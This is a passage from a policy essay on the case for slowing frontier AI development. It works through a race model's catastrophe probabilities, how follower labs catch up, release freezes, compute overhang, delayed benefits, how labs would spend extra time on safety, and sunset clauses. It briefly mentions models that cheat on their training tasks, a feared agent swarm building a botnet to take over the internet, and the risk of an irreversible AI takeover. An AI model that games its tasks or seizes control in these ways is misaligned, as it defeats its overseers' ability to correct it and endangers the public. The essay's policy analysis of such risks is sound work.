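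This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project's preference for having the extra time late. But Gan's main case keeps the speed of learning constant, so it leaves out how more capable AI could help safety research. If stronger systems doubled that speed during the later pause, the pause would also lower the chance of catastrophe to 72%. Nobody has measured how much stronger systems speed up safety research.

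### What a common rule achieves in the model

Gan compares a free race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab. The table shows the results for three labs. Gan gives every figure except the 16 months, which follows from Gan's formulas.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
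| Free race, but 25% of computing power must go to safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% makes safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast, but the labs respond by putting everything else into capability research, which speeds up the race and cancels part of the benefit. If a common rule also limited capability research, the same safety share would bring the chance of catastrophe down to 4.1%.

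Gan applies this result to the White House Accord. The accord's audits could lower the risk if they led labs to do more safety work. But in the model, each lab would still gain as much from hurrying as before.

A year of delay achieves 28 of the 69 percentage points that the unlimited rule does, and the other 41 take more than three further years. The year would be more useful if more of it fell in the second half of the capability range, which is more dangerous. Under a constant research share, about 11 of the 12 extra months fall in the first half. Computing power keeps growing, so the labs still cross the second half in less than four months.

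Gan's model may understate the risk of waiting, because state hazard in the model depends on how capable a system is and not on how many copies are running. Under the unlimited common rule, nearly 95% of computing power would serve customers, compared with 45% in the free race. If danger also grows with the number of agents at work, a slowdown in which more copies of existing models run adds more risk than the model includes.

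### Why these figures are not forecasts

Gan's 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which a cap on each company's risk reduces the chance of an irreversible AI takeover to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment is, and offers the numbers only "for the sake of example".

Gan builds on this example, so the two sets of figures aren't independent evidence. Gan also sets the speed at which safety knowledge grows so that a year's pause produces the 40%. The large benefit of delay is therefore largely an assumption of the model.

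The comparison between arrangements is more reliable than the percentages. If safety knowledge grew a quarter more slowly, racing labs would face an 89% chance of catastrophe, and the unlimited common rule would still lower it to about 7%. If the danger at full speed were 25%, the rule would lower it to 3.8%. The rule helps in both cases, but it reduces the risk by more than 80 percentage points in the first and 21 in the second, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much delay is justified.

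### How a follower catches up

A slowdown can also change how many labs are in the lead. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and drops to half speed, while a follower not covered by the slowdown continues at full speed. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the follower is three months behind after six months and draws level after 12.

This assumes that the follower would advance as fast without the leader to copy. But the AI Futures Project expects China to need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. If the American lead is six months, that would mean Chinese labs advance at about half their present speed on their own.

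Suppose that half of a follower's progress is its own and the other half comes from copying the leader, so that half speeds up or slows down in proportion to the leader's progress. If the leader drops to half speed, the follower drops to 75%. The gap then shrinks by only a quarter of a month every month, so the follower needs 24 months to close a six-month gap. Once it catches up, it has nothing left to copy, so it also slows to half speed and doesn't pull ahead.

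The next table applies both assumptions to the strongest Chinese labs, using their distance from the top of Epoch AI's index in June 2026. In this scenario, a rule halves the speed of every American lab for a year. The distances are in months of progress at the old pace.

| Lab | Months behind at the start | After a year, if it doesn't depend on copying | After a year, if half its progress depends on copying |
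|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 6.9 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Z.ai | 7.3 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Moonshot | 8.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 3.9 | 6.9 |

With a cut-off of three months, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading labs at the start. After a year, there are still only two if the Chinese labs depend on copying, but five if they don't, in which case American labs would face three more close rivals when the rule ended.

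A slowdown can give defenders more time before open-weight models match the abilities closed models already have, but less time before they match new ones. An independent open-weight developer that is six months behind needs six months to match an existing ability, whether or not the leader slows down. If the developer relies on copying and drops to 75% of its speed, it needs eight months. For new abilities, defenders lose time because after six months at half speed, the leader is only three months ahead of an independent developer. When the leader reaches the next dangerous ability, defenders have three months instead of six to prepare before an open model has it too.

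A slowdown that excludes open-weight developers could make accidents inside the leading labs less likely while giving hospitals and software companies less warning of new attacks. Including those developers would solve the problem, but that would require an international agreement.

Computing power and better security could both keep followers further back. Anthropic says democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*, Elon Musk expects that lead to fade because he thinks China will eventually build its own lithography machines, which are used to make advanced chips. On security, the AI Futures Project warns that in a race, China might get the strongest models soon after American labs finish them. If the labs used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could have a longer lead when it matters most.

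### Slowing releases but not research

Outlook India reports that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In July, he had made a related proposal, described in CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview*. Competitors, including Chinese ones, would have one or two weeks to inspect each other's major models before release and report dangers to their governments. A government would step in if a company failed to deal with serious concerns. Both proposals would change how companies release models without restricting development.

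Withholding the first model with a new dangerous ability protects people from misuse. A delay in release is also easier to check than a limit on research, because everyone can see what a lab sells. A review by competitors might also catch a fault that the lab's own staff missed, but two weeks is little time, and competitors gain from a late launch.

Holding back releases has a serious flaw as a general way to slow AI down, because it can widen the gap between labs' internal models and public ones. Suppose all labs stop releasing new models for a year while their research continues at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year. The gap would grow by 14 points, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. If the labs instead halved the speed of their research and kept releasing models as before, the frontier would rise by seven points and the gap would not grow.

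A release freeze also gives safety researchers no extra time before the next level of capability, because labs still reach it on the same date. The remaining danger comes from using models internally and training stronger ones. The Hugging Face attack came from both and didn't depend on a release. In September, Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a swarm could start from a lab's own test runs.

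Labs might even speed up capability research, because a lab has less reason to reserve chips for serving new models if they earn nothing from customers. In Gan's model, moving all the computing power that serves customers into capability research would raise the chance of catastrophe as much as adding a fourth lab. Governments and outside researchers would also know less about what the labs had built.

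### Computing power that piles up

Labs and their suppliers would probably keep building data centres during a slowdown. When the limits end, the labs could turn all those chips to research at once, and AI might advance faster than it would have without the slowdown. The AI Futures Project calls this unused capacity "dry tinder".

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, even during a halt, so labs have four times as much after a year. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles. The takeoff then lasts about 11 months instead of 18, and a 12-month halt delays its end by only about five months. By Gan's formulas, the halt lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 52%, compared with 40% if computing power had not grown. The growth in computing power therefore removes about a third of the halt's benefit but doesn't make the halt harmful.

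Renting the extra chips to customers wouldn't prevent this, because a lab could quickly switch them back to research. A government could lift the limits in stages, so that the share of computing power labs use for research rises slowly as their total grows. It could also limit the construction of data centres. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. It argues that even such a rough limit would cause a significant delay, because self-improving AI needs so much new capacity. Such large data centres are hard to hide, so this limit would be easier to check than one on research.

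A cap on construction would be expensive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and investors would resist a rule that stopped it halfway. The problem is smaller for a US-only slowdown of a year or so than for an international one lasting many years, because less computing power would accumulate.

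### Benefits that arrive later

Slower progress also delays any benefits from AI. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that slowing down "should not be taken lightly". It says the case for a slowdown depends on several claims, including that labs are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would be seriously dangerous.

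Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how large the danger is. Suppose powerful AI would bring 50 years of equally valuable benefits. Waiting a year would lose 2% of them, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about two percentage points. No delay could do that for someone who puts the danger at 1%, but for someone who puts it at 25%, a year that removed even a tenth of the danger, or 2.5 points, would be enough. This calculation assumes that later benefits can make up for a lost year, which isn't true for a patient who dies during the delay.

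The cost also depends on what the rule limits. Customers, doctors and scientists could keep using existing models and finding new uses for them. Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says most of the people he knows who signed the open letter have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Such a rule would mainly prevent a sudden acceleration, and would postpone far fewer benefits than Gan's unlimited common rule, which stretches an 18-month takeoff to almost six years.

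Some people think a slowdown could bring AI's benefits sooner. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up this view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI's two pauses after security failures in 2026 show that accidents cause delays too, although the pauses lasted less than a month in total.

### Time that labs waste

A slowdown doesn't help if nobody uses the extra time for work that needs it. Amodei opposed earlier calls for a pause, including those in 2023, because he says the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an older piece from AI Impacts, lists a similar objection, that researchers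 may do their best safety work just before AI becomes dangerous.

That argument now favours a slowdown, if Amodei is right that today's models give researchers plenty to study. Labs can examine real break-ins and models that cheat on their tasks. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, also quoted by thezvi, would use the time to learn how models work inside, automate alignment research, build stronger controls on AI systems, give outside auditors practice and prepare for biological attacks. Some of this takes time however many people work on it. Auditors, for instance, gain experience only by following real models through development.

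The labs' own priorities are a reason to doubt that a shared slowdown would make deployment safer. In August 2026 Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation gave a personal estimate that about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers worked on the alignment and control problems that matter most for self-improving AI. He thought hiring couldn't close the gap quickly enough, so OpenAI's leaders would have to move people from other projects. His estimate suggests that progress depends heavily on staffing. If OpenAI moved 200 people to these problems, they would do in about five weeks as much work as 20 people do in a year, though newcomers would need training and some experiments can't be hurried.

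Shavit also distinguishes repairs from solutions. A lab can block a model's latest way of cheating and have a usable product within a month, while the underlying problem grows with each new model. He suggests a more ambitious test, in which a lab removes every known opportunity to cheat from old training tasks, trains a model on them and checks whether it still tries to cheat. Time spent on work like this is more likely to produce knowledge that still applies to stronger systems, which is the kind that lowers the hazard in Gan's model.

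A slowdown rule can make labs less likely to waste the extra time by requiring something of them in return. A minimum share of resources for safety work and a cap on risk both do this, but a halt on training alone does not. Outside evaluators could report how many people and chips each lab had moved to safety work, which would show within weeks whether the lab was using the time.

### Limits that never end

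A temporary rule can stay in force after it is no longer needed. Officials who gain the power to stop AI development may not want to give it up, and established companies may come to like the protection from newcomers. No test can prove that advanced AI is completely safe, so an opponent could always ask for another year of delay.

Competition with China makes a permanent American rule unlikely, and the AI Futures Project expects domestic rules to have "a fairly limited shelf-life". An international agreement could last for decades, so it is much more likely to become permanent. It is also more likely to give researchers the several years that Gan's unlimited rule requires.

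Legislators could write an expiry date into the law, so that the limits end unless they vote to renew them. This would keep the limits from becoming permanent by default, but labs would know when they end and could prepare data and chips for that day. The law could instead lift the limits once there is enough evidence of safety, such as a safety case that outside assessors accept. Labs would then have no fixed date to prepare for, but people may disagree about how much evidence is enough. A law could combine the two by easing the limits in steps as labs meet published standards, and requiring a new vote after two years to keep whatever limits remain.
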